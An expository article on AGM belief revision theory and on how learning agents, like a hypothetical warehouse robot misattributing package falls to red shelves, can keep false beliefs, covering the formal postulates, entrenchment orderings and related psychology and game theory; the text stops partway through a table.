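# AGM belief revision and the entrenchment of false beliefs in learning agents

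## How a learning agent can succeed with a false belief

Belief revision is how an agent changes its beliefs when it learns something new. New information often conflicts with the agent's existing beliefs, and logic alone does not determine which of them to give up. Belief revision theory studies which ways of choosing are rational. Its dominant form is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences and places conditions, the AGM postulates, on how that set may change.

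The subject took shape in the mid-1980s, when research in computer science and philosophy converged, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). Computer scientists needed procedures for updating databases. In 1979 Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems, programs that record which beliefs rest on which others, and in 1983 Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi introduced priorities among database entries. Philosophers reached the same problem by studying how scientific theories change. Isaac Levi posed many of its central questions in the 1970s and built much of the formal framework, and William Harper's 1977 work also had a lasting influence. Of the three people AGM is named after, Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had worked on conditional ("if ... then") sentences.

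An AGM operation takes a set of beliefs and a new sentence and returns a new set of beliefs. It does not model where the sentence came from. This is a large omission for an agent that learns by acting, because the agent's beliefs guide its actions, and its actions help determine what it learns next. Such an agent might follow the postulates and still keep a false belief, especially one that keeps producing correct results.

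### The robot and the red shelves

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Chang, 2026) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that sees packages fall from red shelves and concludes that red shelves cause falls. The real cause is activity at a nearby loading dock, which also explains why red shelves and falls are correlated. In Chang's figures, packages fall seven times in ten when the robot observes a red shelf, but one time in ten from a red shelf set up far from the dock.

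Suppose every red shelf stands beside the dock, where traffic shakes the floor, and every grey shelf stands at the quiet end of the building. Colour has no effect. The robot stops using red shelves and puts its packages on grey ones. Losses drop from seven in ten to one in ten, and the belief about colour appears to have passed a test.

The case is a thought experiment with assumed numbers. *Trivium* (2026) specifies a simulated warehouse with eight robots, thirty shelf locations and a hidden common cause, but does not run the simulation.

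The robot counts as a learning agent because it chooses actions, receives a signal about their results and adjusts its later choices. Its signal is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the result is correct, such as a point for each package still on its shelf at the end of the day. The robot would earn the same points if it avoided the dock for the right reason. A belief here is a sentence that the agent accepts and acts on, such as "red shelves make packages fall". Some artificial agents store such sentences in a text file, or as arrows in a diagram of causes, where anyone can inspect them. In other systems, the "belief" is researchers' interpretation of a pattern of behaviour, which can be wrong.

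The robot's good record is a *spurious success*, meaning a correct outcome reached through a false belief or faulty reasoning. Chang also calls this "aleatoric success", which suggests a lucky throw of the dice. That name fits the shelf case poorly, because the robot's rule works every day and will keep working as long as the red shelves stay by the dock.

The drop in losses favours the belief about colour over the idea that packages fall at random, since random falls would have continued at the old rate. But it does not favour that belief over the idea that the dock is to blame, because both predict the drop equally well. A robot that weighed these two explanations properly would remain undecided. Chang contends that outcome reward instead strengthens the faulty causal model behind each success, so the agent grows more committed to the error. The shelf story illustrates this mechanism but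 gives no evidence that it operates in real systems.

Researchers have, however, documented the first part of this process, in which training on rewards produces a rule that tracks the wrong feature. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes standard agents as exploiting any feature that correlates with reward, whether or not it causes the reward, and failing when the correlation breaks. The agents in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) learned to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematical ones with a Python interpreter. The factual training questions also contained a textual cue irrelevant to which tool the task required. When the researchers added the cue to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web.

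### Observing and intervening

Colour and dock activity are hard to tell apart in the warehouse because the robot only ever encounters them together. Separating them requires an intervention, which means setting a variable's value rather than just observing it. Chang explains that observing a variable gives information about what caused it, while intervening on it does not. If the robot sees that a shelf is red, it can infer that the shelf is probably by the dock and that packages on it are therefore at risk. If a worker paints a shelf red, the new colour doesn't support that inference.

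Repainting a shelf would expose the robot's mistake. A grey shelf at the quiet end would still lose one package in ten after a worker painted it red, and a dockside shelf would still lose seven in ten after being painted grey.

A robot can act on the world all day without intervening in the sense needed to test a causal belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines an intervention as an "appropriately exogenous causal process" with no essential connection to human action. "Exogenous" means that the change comes from outside the system under study, so it does not depend on the other causes at work there. Sunlight bleaching the dockside shelves could be an intervention on their colour, just as a painter repainting them could. The robot's own routine does not test whether colour matters, because whenever it chooses a grey shelf over a red one, it also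 chooses the quiet end over the dock. Colour and place change together, so the result cannot show which of them mattered.

Chang's two figures need the same care. The figure of seven in ten comes from red shelves as the robot finds them, and the one in ten from a red shelf far from the dock. Since the shelves differ in place but not in colour, the comparison shows that red is not enough to make packages fall. Measuring the effect of colour directly would require comparing red and grey shelves in the same spot.

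### Two meanings of "entrenchment"

The word "entrenchment" has a technical sense in AGM and a looser one in work on learning, and they are easily confused.

Gärdenfors introduced the technical sense of entrenchment to guide an agent that has to give up some of its beliefs. The agent ranks its beliefs by how reluctant it would be to give each one up, and drops the lowest-ranked first. This ranking is called the *entrenchment ordering*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a more entrenched belief is one that is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, or has more "epistemic value". A law of nature usually ranks above a single observed fact because it explains more. The ranking does not depend on whether a belief is true. A high rank is not a defect, since an agent that dropped the law of gravity after one odd sensor reading would be reasoning badly.

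In the looser sense, entrenchment is a failure. Chang uses "aleatoric entrenchment" for cases where rewards commit an agent more and more firmly to a wrong causal model. Here, *entrenchment of a false belief* means more generally that the belief persists or grows stronger as the agent keeps learning.

Either can occur without the other. The robot might rank its belief about red shelves very low, ready to drop it at the first contradiction, and still hold it for years because no contradiction arrives. The ordering matters only when the robot has to give up a belief, and it can then protect the false one. "Red shelves make packages fall" is a general claim that seems to explain many separate accidents, and by Gärdenfors's standard that is a reason to rank it above a single report that a red shelf held its load. If such a report did arrive, the robot might blame its camera and keep the false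 belief.

### Actions that shield a belief from evidence

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) calls it a learning trap, which it defines as a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) used a version of Rich and Gureckis's task that closely resembles the warehouse case. Participants met cartoon bees that varied in four features, such as whether they had spots or stripes and whether they had antennae. Participants gained one point for approaching a friendly bee and lost five for approaching a dangerous one. Avoiding a bee left their score unchanged, but they didn't learn whether it was dangerous. A bee was dangerous only if it had two particular features together, for example spots and antennae.

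Many participants settled on a simpler rule, such as avoiding every bee with spots. This rule is false, because spotted bees without antennae are friendly. But it is sensible for a learner who has noticed only the spots, since half of the spotted bees are dangerous and approaching one loses two points on average. A learner who stops approaching spotted bees is never stung again. People who followed such a rule were typically convinced that they had mastered the task. They were missing honey from the friendly bees they avoided, but they couldn't discover this without approaching those bees.

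In the original study by Rich and Gureckis, about 45 per cent of participants ended with a one-feature rule and about 20 per cent found the correct one. Budiono and colleagues found that roughly half of their participants fell into the trap. In their second experiment, 19 trapped participants completed another 64 learning trials alone, and none discovered the correct rule. Other trapped participants saw the choices of a partner who used the correct rule and approached bees that they had been avoiding. A third of them learned the rule, even though they never saw the outcomes of the partner's choices.

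Game theorists reached a similar result for fully rational learners. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's beliefs are correct about everything the player's own conduct lets them observe, but may be wrong about the rest. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) examines which false beliefs can last among players who are patient enough to experiment. Its main example is a law in the Code of Hammurabi under which an accused man jumped into a river. If he drowned, he was guilty, and if he survived, his accuser was put to death. A society that believed lightning strikes criminals would soon lose that belief, because young people would try a few crimes and notice that lightning didn't strike them. The belief that the river spares the innocent lasts longer because only an accuser can test it, by making a false accusation. When crime is rare, people seldom get the chance to accuse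 anyone, so they would gain little from an experiment whose result they would hardly ever use.

The paper's results concern a class of games, so they apply to the warehouse only by analogy. The robot's easiest experiment is to load a red shelf again. All the red shelves stand by the dock, so the package will probably fall and the robot's belief will seem correct. An informative experiment takes two steps, repainting or moving a shelf and then loading it, but the robot's normal work gives it no reason to take the first step.

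Acting on some false beliefs exposes the error. If the robot believed that red shelves were the safest, it would load them, lose most of its packages and have strong reason to revise the belief. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* draws this contrast for economic policy. A government's false belief may lead it to adopt a new policy whose consequences reveal the error, but in a self-confirming equilibrium, acting on the false belief produces no data against that belief. The most worrying false beliefs are therefore those that lead an agent to avoid something.

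*Epistemic Traps* (2026) proves that an agent that never takes a certain action gains no information about its risk, so any belief about that risk is stable. The same proof shows that an agent that does try the action settles on whichever belief allowed by its model is closest to the observed frequency, and the model may not allow the true one. A robot whose model leaves out the dock could learn that red paint is harmless and still not know why packages fall.

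*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) examines "policy confounding", in which an artificial agent's behaviour shapes what it observes and so sustains misleading correlations between observations and rewards. Suau finds that the advantage function, commonly used in training, weakens this effect by reducing the influence of actions the agent already favours. Learning from rewards therefore does not entrench all false correlations equally.

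A false belief can also last when it visibly lowers an agent's score. The agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) learned by writing notes to themselves in memory files, and some performed worse after 30 hours than agents with no experience. One had noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted the note, the agent built taller towers. The robot's belief about red shelves is harder to detect because it doesn't visibly lower the robot's score.

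### Four positions on the problem

Defenders of AGM can reply that revision leaves every belief about the warehouse open to correction. If the robot comes to accept a sentence that contradicts its theory of red shelves, it must give up the theory. On this view, the robot reasons correctly but lacks evidence.

A second position concerns repeated revision. Each revision can change the ordering that guides the next, and this change can follow any of several rules. Researchers who study this hold that an agent is guaranteed to reach the truth under only some of these rules.

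Others object that AGM represents beliefs as a bare set of sentences, which can include "red shelves make packages fall" without recording that the belief rests on a few sightings beside the dock. An agent that kept track of its reasons, as Doyle's systems did, could see how little evidence supports the belief and withdraw it when that support fails.

Chang's "epistemic regret minimisation", the most recent proposal, penalises the agent whenever its causal model wrongly predicts the effect of an intervention, even if the task went well. The robot could then be penalised for its false theory even on a day when no package fell. Chang presents the method as a form of AGM revision and offers a proof that it prevents the entrenchment of false beliefs.

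## The AGM postulates and the entrenchment ordering

Suppose the warehouse robot has put a package on shelf 12. Its camera shows a red shelf, and it believes that every red shelf drops its packages, so it concludes that this package fell during the night. The robot's rule has no exceptions in this example because AGM has no probabilities. In the morning a worker reports that the package is still there. If the robot accepts the report, it must give up either the rule or the belief that shelf 12 is red. The AGM postulates limit how it may respond, and an entrenchment ordering determines which of the two beliefs it gives up.

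### Belief sets and the three operations

The set of sentences that the robot believes, K, must be a *belief set*, which means that it contains everything that follows from it. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A. Let r stand for "shelf 12 is red" and f for "the package on shelf 12 fell". A robot that believes r and r → f ("if shelf 12 is red, its package fell") then also believes f. It also believes endless trivial consequences, such as "shelf 12 is red or shelf 13 is blue", which no real agent could list in full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi addresses this problem by treating a belief set as what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has worked it out.

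Three operations change a belief set:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing. Its result is Cn(K ∪ {p}), the consequences of the old beliefs and p together.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the whole consistent.

Expansion makes the belief set inconsistent when the new sentence contradicts the old beliefs. If the robot added ¬f ("the package did not fall") without removing f, it would believe every sentence, because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

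Expansion has only one possible result, but contraction and revision usually have several, so AGM states conditions that any reasonable version of them should meet instead of defining them by a formula. *Belief revision and rational inference* (Freund and Lehmann, 1994) sets out the assumptions behind these conditions: the agent has good reason to trust the new information over its old beliefs, it tries to keep as many of those beliefs as it can, and the world is not changing. If a worker repainted shelf 12 overnight, the robot's belief that it was red would be out of date, not mistaken. Researchers model that kind of change with a separate operation called *update*.

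### The eight postulates for revision

In the table below, p ∧ q means "p and q", p ↔ q means "p if and only if q", ∈ means "is in", and ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Postulate | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent accepts the input. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the input. |
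| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the input does not contradict its old beliefs, the agent adds it and removes nothing. |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is consistent | The agent contradicts itself only if the input is itself a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q is a logical truth, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together gives the agent no belief that it would lack after revising by p and then adding q. |
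| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q fits with the result of revising by p, learning both together gives the agent every belief that it would have after revising by p and then adding q. |

The first six AGM postulates are the basic ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the success postulate the most controversial of these, because an agent might reasonably refuse to believe a sufficiently implausible report. Some later theories allow the agent to refuse.

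The basic postulates barely constrain how the robot responds to the worker's report. Vacuity does not apply, because ¬f contradicts what the robot believes. Inclusion holds trivially, because K + ¬f contains every sentence in the language. The other basic postulates require the robot to accept ¬f, avoid contradiction, believe the consequences of its beliefs and ignore differences of wording. It can meet these requirements whether it gives up the rule or the belief that the shelf is red.

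The last two postulates connect the agent's responses to different inputs. Suppose that if the robot learned only that the package stayed up, it would keep its rule and have no view about where shelf 12 stands. Now suppose the worker instead reports in one message that the package stayed up and that the shelf stands at the quiet end of the building. The location is consistent with what the robot would have believed after the shorter report, so the robot must add it to those beliefs and still keep its rule.

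Hans Rott found a single condition that, given the basic six postulates, is equivalent to the two about conjunctions. When an agent learns "p or q", the result must equal K ∗ p, or K ∗ q, or the beliefs that those two share. If the robot hears that shelf 3 or shelf 9 kept its package, it must respond as if it had heard this about shelf 3, or about shelf 9, or keep only the beliefs both responses share. Its response shows which of the two it finds easier to believe, or that it finds them equally easy. The two postulates therefore require the agent to behave as if it had a ranking.

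Not everyone accepts that requirement. In *Belief Revision Theory*, Lin discusses a case adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who used the original against a principle that follows from subexpansion. An agent believes that the composer Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. If it learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, it no longer knows whether both are Italian or both French, but it has no reason to change its mind about Satie. Suppose it learns instead that Verdi is a compatriot of both Bizet and Satie. It seems reasonable for the agent to wonder whether all three are Italian or all three French. But subexpansion requires it to conclude that all three are French, because the first report alone would leave it believing that Satie is French, and the claim that Verdi and Satie are compatriots is compatible with that.

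A defender of AGM can reply that this conclusion is sensible, because it requires correcting the nationality of only one composer, while "all three are Italian" requires correcting two. An agent that ranks possibilities by how many corrections they require satisfies the postulate. Stalnaker's agent does not treat one correction about Verdi as comparable with two about the other composers. The dispute is over whether a rational agent must be able to compare every pair of possibilities.

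### Contraction and the dispute over recovery

AGM usually constructs revision from contraction, using the *Levi identity*:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first gives up the negation of the input and then adds the input. For the robot, this means giving up f and then adding ¬f. The *Harper identity* goes in the other direction:

K ÷ p = K ∩ (K ∗ ¬p)

When an agent gives up p, it keeps exactly those old beliefs that would survive learning that p is false. An account of how agents give up beliefs therefore also gives an account of how they revise them, and vice versa.

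Contraction has eight postulates of its own.

| Postulate | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result is a belief set. |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | The agent gains no beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | Giving up what one does not believe changes nothing. |
| Success | If p is not a logical truth, then p ∉ K ÷ p | The agent no longer believes p. |
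| Extensionality | If p ↔ q is a logical truth, then K ÷ p = K ÷ q | Wording makes no difference. |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Adding p back restores every lost belief. |
| Conjunctive overlap | (K ÷ p) ∩ (K ÷ q) ⊆ K ÷ (p ∧ q) | A belief that survives giving up p, and also survives giving up q, survives giving up "p and q". |
| Conjunctive inclusion | If p ∉ K ÷ (p ∧ q), then K ÷ (p ∧ q) ⊆ K ÷ p | If giving up "p and q" costs the agent p, it costs at least as much as giving up p alone. |

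Recovery is the most debated of the AGM postulates. It is meant to prevent needless loss of beliefs, and in simple cases it seems right. If someone stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket and then finds the dollar, they return to their earlier beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to the recovery postulate. A reader reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and believes it. A friend then says the book is a novel, and the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source reports that she had a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only source for this was the novel.

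This happens because recovery requires the reader to keep the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter", which they believed only because they believed the novel. The conditional remains in the belief set even when the reader no longer trusts the novel at all.

Replacing recovery has proved difficult. Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an alternative, *severe withdrawal*, which avoids recovery but connects unrelated beliefs. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, at least one of these beliefs cannot be given up without losing the other. Almeida and Casals (2026) report in their survey *From Doyle to AGM* that no weaker substitute for recovery has won wide acceptance.

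The dispute makes no difference to revision, however. When an agent revises by p, it first gives up ¬p, and recovery requires it to keep conditionals of the form "if ¬p, then x". It then adds p, which entails all these conditionals, so the agent ends up believing them whether or not its contraction satisfied recovery.

### Partial meet contraction

The postulates specify which results are acceptable but not how to reach them. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) gave a procedure called *partial meet contraction*.

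To give up f, the robot first considers every way of doing so that loses as little as possible. The results are the *remainders*, the subsets of K that do not imply f but would if any lost belief were restored. Assume for simplicity that the robot's language contains only r, f and the sentences built from them. Its belief set then has exactly two remainders. One consists of r and its consequences, so it keeps the colour of the shelf but loses the rule. The other consists of r ↔ f ("shelf 12 is red if and only if its package fell") and its consequences, which include the rule r → f but not the colour.

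A *selection function*, γ, picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps the beliefs that all the chosen remainders share. With K ⊥ p for the set of remainders, the formula is:

K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

The agent could always choose a single remainder. This minimises its losses, but after revising by something that contradicts its beliefs, it would believe either the sentence or its negation for every sentence in its language. If it instead always chose all the remainders, after such a revision it would believe only the input and what follows from it. Partial meet contraction allows the whole range between these extremes.

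Alchourrón and colleagues proved two representation theorems, each showing that a set of postulates and a procedure define the same operations. A contraction satisfies the six basic postulates, including recovery, exactly when it is a partial meet contraction. It satisfies all eight exactly when its selection function also picks the best remainders under a transitive ranking. Both results extend to revision through the Levi identity.

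### The entrenchment ordering

Ranking remainders is awkward because each is a large set of sentences. Gärdenfors's entrenchment ordering ranks single sentences instead. p ≤ q means that q is at least as entrenched as p, and p < q means that q is more entrenched. The ordering must meet five conditions.

- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ s, then p ≤ s.
- Dominance: if q follows from p, then p ≤ q.
- Conjunctiveness: either p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q).
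- Minimality: if K is consistent, then p is outside K exactly when p ≤ q for every q.
- Maximality: if q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth.

Dominance holds because an agent cannot give up a consequence of p and still believe p. It limits how far an agent can favour general laws. "Every red shelf drops its packages" implies that shelf 12 drops its packages if it is red, so the law can never rank above that instance. The law can still rank above the belief that shelf 12 is red, because neither implies the other.

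Conjunctiveness and dominance together imply that a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. To give up "p and q", an agent needs to give up only p or q, and it gives up the less entrenched one.

Minimality puts every sentence the agent does not believe at the bottom of the ordering. Maximality reserves the top for logical truths, so the robot may rank its rule very high, but not so high that it can't be revised. The first three conditions also imply that the agent can compare any two sentences, an assumption that Stalnaker's example of the composers gives reason to doubt.

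An entrenchment ordering determines a contraction by the following rule, where p ∨ q means "p or q":

q is in K ÷ p exactly when q is in K and either p < (p ∨ q) or p is a logical truth.

An agent can give up p and keep q if p ∨ q is more entrenched than p. Since p ∨ q is false only if both p and q are false, this means the agent finds it harder to believe that both are false than that p is false. Severe withdrawal uses a seemingly simpler test, whether q itself is more entrenched than p, but it can make an agent that gives up a belief about cars also give up an unrelated belief about Shakespeare.

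Peppas and Williams (1995), in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*, give the matching rule for revision:

q is in K ∗ p exactly when either ¬p < (¬p ∨ q) or ¬p is a logical truth.

Gärdenfors and Makinson are credited with proving that a revision satisfies all eight postulates if and only if this rule produces it from an ordering that meets the five conditions.

### Ranking possible worlds

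A belief set can also be represented by possible worlds, which are easier to picture. A *possible world* is one way for each sentence to be true or false. With only r (the shelf is red) and f (the package fell), there are four possible worlds. A belief set corresponds to the worlds in which all its sentences are true, so an agent that rules out more worlds has more beliefs. The robot believes both r and f, which leaves only the world where both are true.

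A *plausibility ordering* ranks the worlds from most to least plausible. It allows ties, but it must be transitive and cover every pair of worlds, and the worlds that fit the agent's current beliefs must come first. In Lin's description, the agent uses this ordering to revise its beliefs by discarding the worlds in which the input is false, keeping the most plausible of the rest, and believing whatever is true in all of those.

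Adam Grove proved in 1988 that a revision satisfies the AGM postulates exactly when some plausibility ordering produces it by this procedure. He pictured the ordering as a system of spheres around the worlds that the agent considers possible, with less plausible worlds further out. When an input contradicts the agent's beliefs, the agent looks in the smallest sphere containing a world where the input is true. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved a version of this result for languages with finitely many basic sentences, like the robot's. In such a language, a single sentence can sum up the whole belief set, which let them reduce the eight postulates to six.

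A plausibility ordering satisfies the postulates. Success holds because the agent keeps only worlds in which the input is true. Vacuity holds because the worlds that fit the agent's present beliefs are the most plausible, so if the input is true in any of them, the agent keeps exactly the ones where it is true. The two postulates about conjunctions hold because, if q is true in some of the most plausible worlds where p is true, the ones where q is true are also the most plausible worlds where "p and q" is true.

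An agent's revisions determine how it orders worlds by plausibility. If the agent learned that one of two worlds was actual and would then believe it was the first, it ranks the first as more plausible. If it would remain undecided, the two are tied. The postulates guarantee that these pairwise comparisons form a single ranking.

This match depends on the language. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) describes three ways it can fail. With infinitely many worlds, there may be no most plausible one, because each is less plausible than some other. In some languages, no set of sentences describes exactly the worlds that the agent has selected. In Horn logic, whose rules have the form "if a and b, then c", some operations satisfy the postulates although no transitive ordering produces them. The paper also proves a more general theorem, which covers every logic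 that defines truth by reference to worlds. The theorem's orderings must compare every pair of worlds but need not be transitive. A transitive ordering is always available if the language can express "or".

A representation theorem shows that two descriptions pick out the same operations, not that the postulates are correct. Lin points out that the theorem can still strengthen the case for AGM. If a search finds no counterexamples to the postulates, and ranking worlds seems, for separate reasons, a sensible way to revise beliefs, then both considerations support the same theory.

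### One report, two robots

Suppose two robots have exactly the beliefs described above, that shelf 12 is red, that its package fell, and that if the shelf is red then the package fell. They differ only in how they rank the worlds they consider false. The camera-first robot considers it more plausible that its rule has failed than that its camera has, and the rule-first robot ranks these the other way around. In the table, 0 marks the most plausible world and 2 the least.

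| World | Camera-first robot | Rule-first robot |
|---|---|---|
| Red, package fell | 0 | 0 |
| Red, package stayed | 1 | 2 |
| Not red, package stayed | 2 | 1 |
| Not red, package fell | 2 | 2 |

Both robots now learn ¬f, that the package did not fall. This eliminates the worlds in the first and last rows. Of the two remaining worlds, the camera-first robot selects "red, package stayed". It still believes the shelf is red, and it gives up the claim that if the shelf is red then the package fell. Since the general rule implies that claim, the robot gives up the rule too. The rule-first robot selects "not red, package stayed". It keeps the rule and concludes that its camera was wrong.

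The entrenchment ordering gives the same results. Peppas and Williams proved a condition for translating between the two kinds of ordering, under which a sentence's entrenchment rank is the implausibility rank of the most plausible world where it is false. The claim r → f is false only in the world "red, package stayed", so it has rank 1 for the camera-first robot and rank 2 for the rule-first robot. The sentence f is false in both worlds where the package stayed, and the more plausible of these has rank 1 for both robots, so f also has rank 1 for both.

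By the revision rule, r → f survives if f is less entrenched than "f or (r → f)", which is logically equivalent to r → f. For the camera-first robot, f and r → f both have entrenchment 1, so it gives up r → f. The rule-first robot keeps r → f because its entrenchment is 2, while that of f is 1. The belief that the shelf is red survives if f is less entrenched than "f or r", which is false only in the world "not red, package stayed". That world has rank 2 for the camera-first robot, which therefore keeps the belief, and rank 1 for the rule-first robot, which gives it up.

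Suppose shelf 12 really is red and a worker moved it to the quiet end of the building before either robot loaded it. The camera-first robot now has only true beliefs about the shelf and its package. The rule-first robot has corrected one error, since it no longer thinks the package fell, but has made another by deciding the shelf is not red. It also keeps the false rule, even though both robots' revisions satisfy all eight postulates.

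### Form without content

The postulates allow many other orderings. The robot's beliefs fix one world at the top, and there are thirteen ways to rank the other three if ties are allowed. Five of these lead the robot to give up the rule and keep its belief about the shelf's colour, and five do the reverse. The remaining three rank the two relevant worlds equally and leave the robot undecided about both the rule and the colour. If the language had a third basic sentence, such as "shelf 12 stands by the dock", and the robot had a settled view on it, there would be 47,293 permissible orderings.

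The postulates permit an ordering that puts every world the agent considers false on the same level. When an input contradicts any of its beliefs, an agent with this ordering ends up believing only the input and its consequences, even though AGM was meant to capture minimal change. Freund and Lehmann report that the main criticism of the postulates is that they constrain revision too little, and in particular that they do not seem to require an agent to keep as much as possible when an input contradicts its beliefs. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson did not try to single out one correct method, because they thought there was probably no unique best way to revise.

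The five entrenchment conditions are just as permissive. They require an ordering to respect logic, so that a consequence never ranks below what implies it, but they don't determine whether the robot should rank its rule above its camera. Gärdenfors recommends favouring beliefs with more explanatory power, but none of the five conditions requires this. Almeida and Casals count it as a practical obstacle that AGM requires a preference ordering but offers little guidance on obtaining one from users, data or experts.

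An entrenchment ordering can be derived from user feedback. *Applying Maxi-adjustment to Adaptive Information Filtering Agents*, by Lau, ter Hofstede and Bruza, describes an agent that filters web pages by learning a user's interests from feedback on the pages it presents. In the paper's example, the user marks five pages as relevant and five as irrelevant. The word "business" appears in all five relevant pages and no others, so the belief that the user wants pages about business gets an entrenchment of 0.856. "Insurance" appears in only one relevant page and scores 0.401, which is below the threshold for recording a belief.

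The agent then uses logic to adjust some of these numbers. In another of their examples, the agent has learned that the user does not want pages about sculpture, with an entrenchment of 0.785. It later learns that the user does not want pages about art, with an entrenchment of 0.856. Its designers had also told it that sculpture is a kind of art. The belief about sculpture now follows from better entrenched beliefs, so the agent raises its entrenchment to 0.856. The entrenchment conditions account for this increase, but the value 0.856 came from the user's feedback.

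The warehouse robot could fill in its ordering in a similar way. Each day that it avoided the red shelves and its packages stayed up, it could raise the entrenchment of its rule about colour. This would violate none of the five conditions, and after enough days the robot would rank the rule above what its camera showed. When the worker reported that the package on shelf 12 was still there, the robot would decide that the shelf was not red.

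## Can a single AGM revision dislodge a false belief?

The robot that ranked its rule above its camera could keep the rule only because it could give up its belief that shelf 12 is red instead. The worker's report that the package did not fall contradicts those two beliefs together, but neither on its own. If the worker had instead reported that shelf 12 is red and that its package is still there, the robot would have had to give up the rule under any entrenchment ordering.

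### What a contradiction guarantees

Three AGM postulates imply that a single revision removes any belief b when the input p is consistent and implies ¬b. Success requires the agent to accept p, closure requires it to believe ¬b as well, and consistency prevents it from also believing b. This holds regardless of how highly the agent ranked b, how long it had held b, or how often it had benefited from acting on b.

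Defenders of AGM can add that the robot could give up any of its beliefs about the warehouse, because maximality and the success postulate for contraction make every belief revisable except logical truths. The negation of a false belief is true, and therefore consistent, so there is always at least one true report that would remove the belief. On this view, the robot keeps its false belief only because it has not received such a report.

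An AGM agent can give up a belief it fully holds, whereas an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising probabilities, can never lower a belief's probability once it is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the ability to give up full beliefs among the major advantages of belief revision models.

The guarantee covers only the removal of b. What replaces b may also be false, as when the rule-first robot decided that its red shelf was not red. Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, complains that the usual models leave out the relation between beliefs and the real world. He also proves that an agent whose input contradicts its beliefs always loses some truth, unless it arrives at the whole truth in one step. Suppose shelf 12 is at the quiet end of the building, but the robot has no belief about where the shelf is. While the robot believed that the package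 fell, it also believed "the package fell or the shelf is at the quiet end", which is true because of its second half. When it learns that the package stayed up, it has to drop this sentence, because otherwise it would conclude that the shelf is at the quiet end without any evidence about the shelf's location. The loss is trivial, but it shows that even revising by a true report can remove true beliefs as well as add them.

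### How conservative AGM is

The robot's policy of keeping its rule until it meets a contradiction also has a philosophical defence. *Epistemic conservatism* is the view that believing something gives a person some justification for continuing to believe it, at least until something counts against it. People forget most of their evidence, but someone who learned years ago that E = mc² and can no longer recall why still seems entitled to believe it. An agent that dropped every belief whose origin it had forgotten would have few left to act on.

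Conservatives usually accept, however, that a belief can lose its justification without being contradicted. In Kevin McCain's 2008 version, this happens when a person has equally good reasons for the belief's negation and the negation fits equally well with their other beliefs. Richard Feldman's example is a detective, Jones, who knows that either Lefty or Righty committed a crime and has equally good evidence against each. If Jones heard the evidence against Lefty first and came to believe Lefty was guilty, McCain's condition requires Jones to suspend judgement once the evidence against Righty is equally good.

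AGM has no such condition. "Righty's fingerprints were at the scene" is compatible with "Lefty did it", so a detective who follows the vacuity postulate adds the fingerprint evidence to her beliefs and still believes that Lefty did it. The robot would treat evidence about the loading dock the same way.

When an input does contradict the agent's beliefs, AGM is less conservative than textbooks and papers often suggest. Rott argues that it follows neither of the two principles they often attribute to it, changing as little as possible and giving up the least entrenched beliefs first. He quotes many statements of this view, including some of his own.

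Rott first shows that changing beliefs "as little as possible" does not single out any revision. One way to measure a change is to list every belief the agent loses or gains. Suppose one robot accepts the worker's original report and still believes that shelf 12 is red, while another forgets everything except the report. The forgetful robot has lost a belief the other kept. But the other robot has gained the belief that "shelf 12 is red and its package stayed up". Neither robot believed this before, and the forgetful one still doesn't. Each list contains something the other lacks, so neither change is smaller. He proves that this holds for any two different revisions by an input that contradicts the agent's beliefs.

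The principle about entrenchment fails too. Consider a third robot with the same beliefs about shelf 12, which ranks the possible worlds like this:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| Red, package fell | 0 |
| Not red, package fell | 1 |
| Red, package stayed | 2 |
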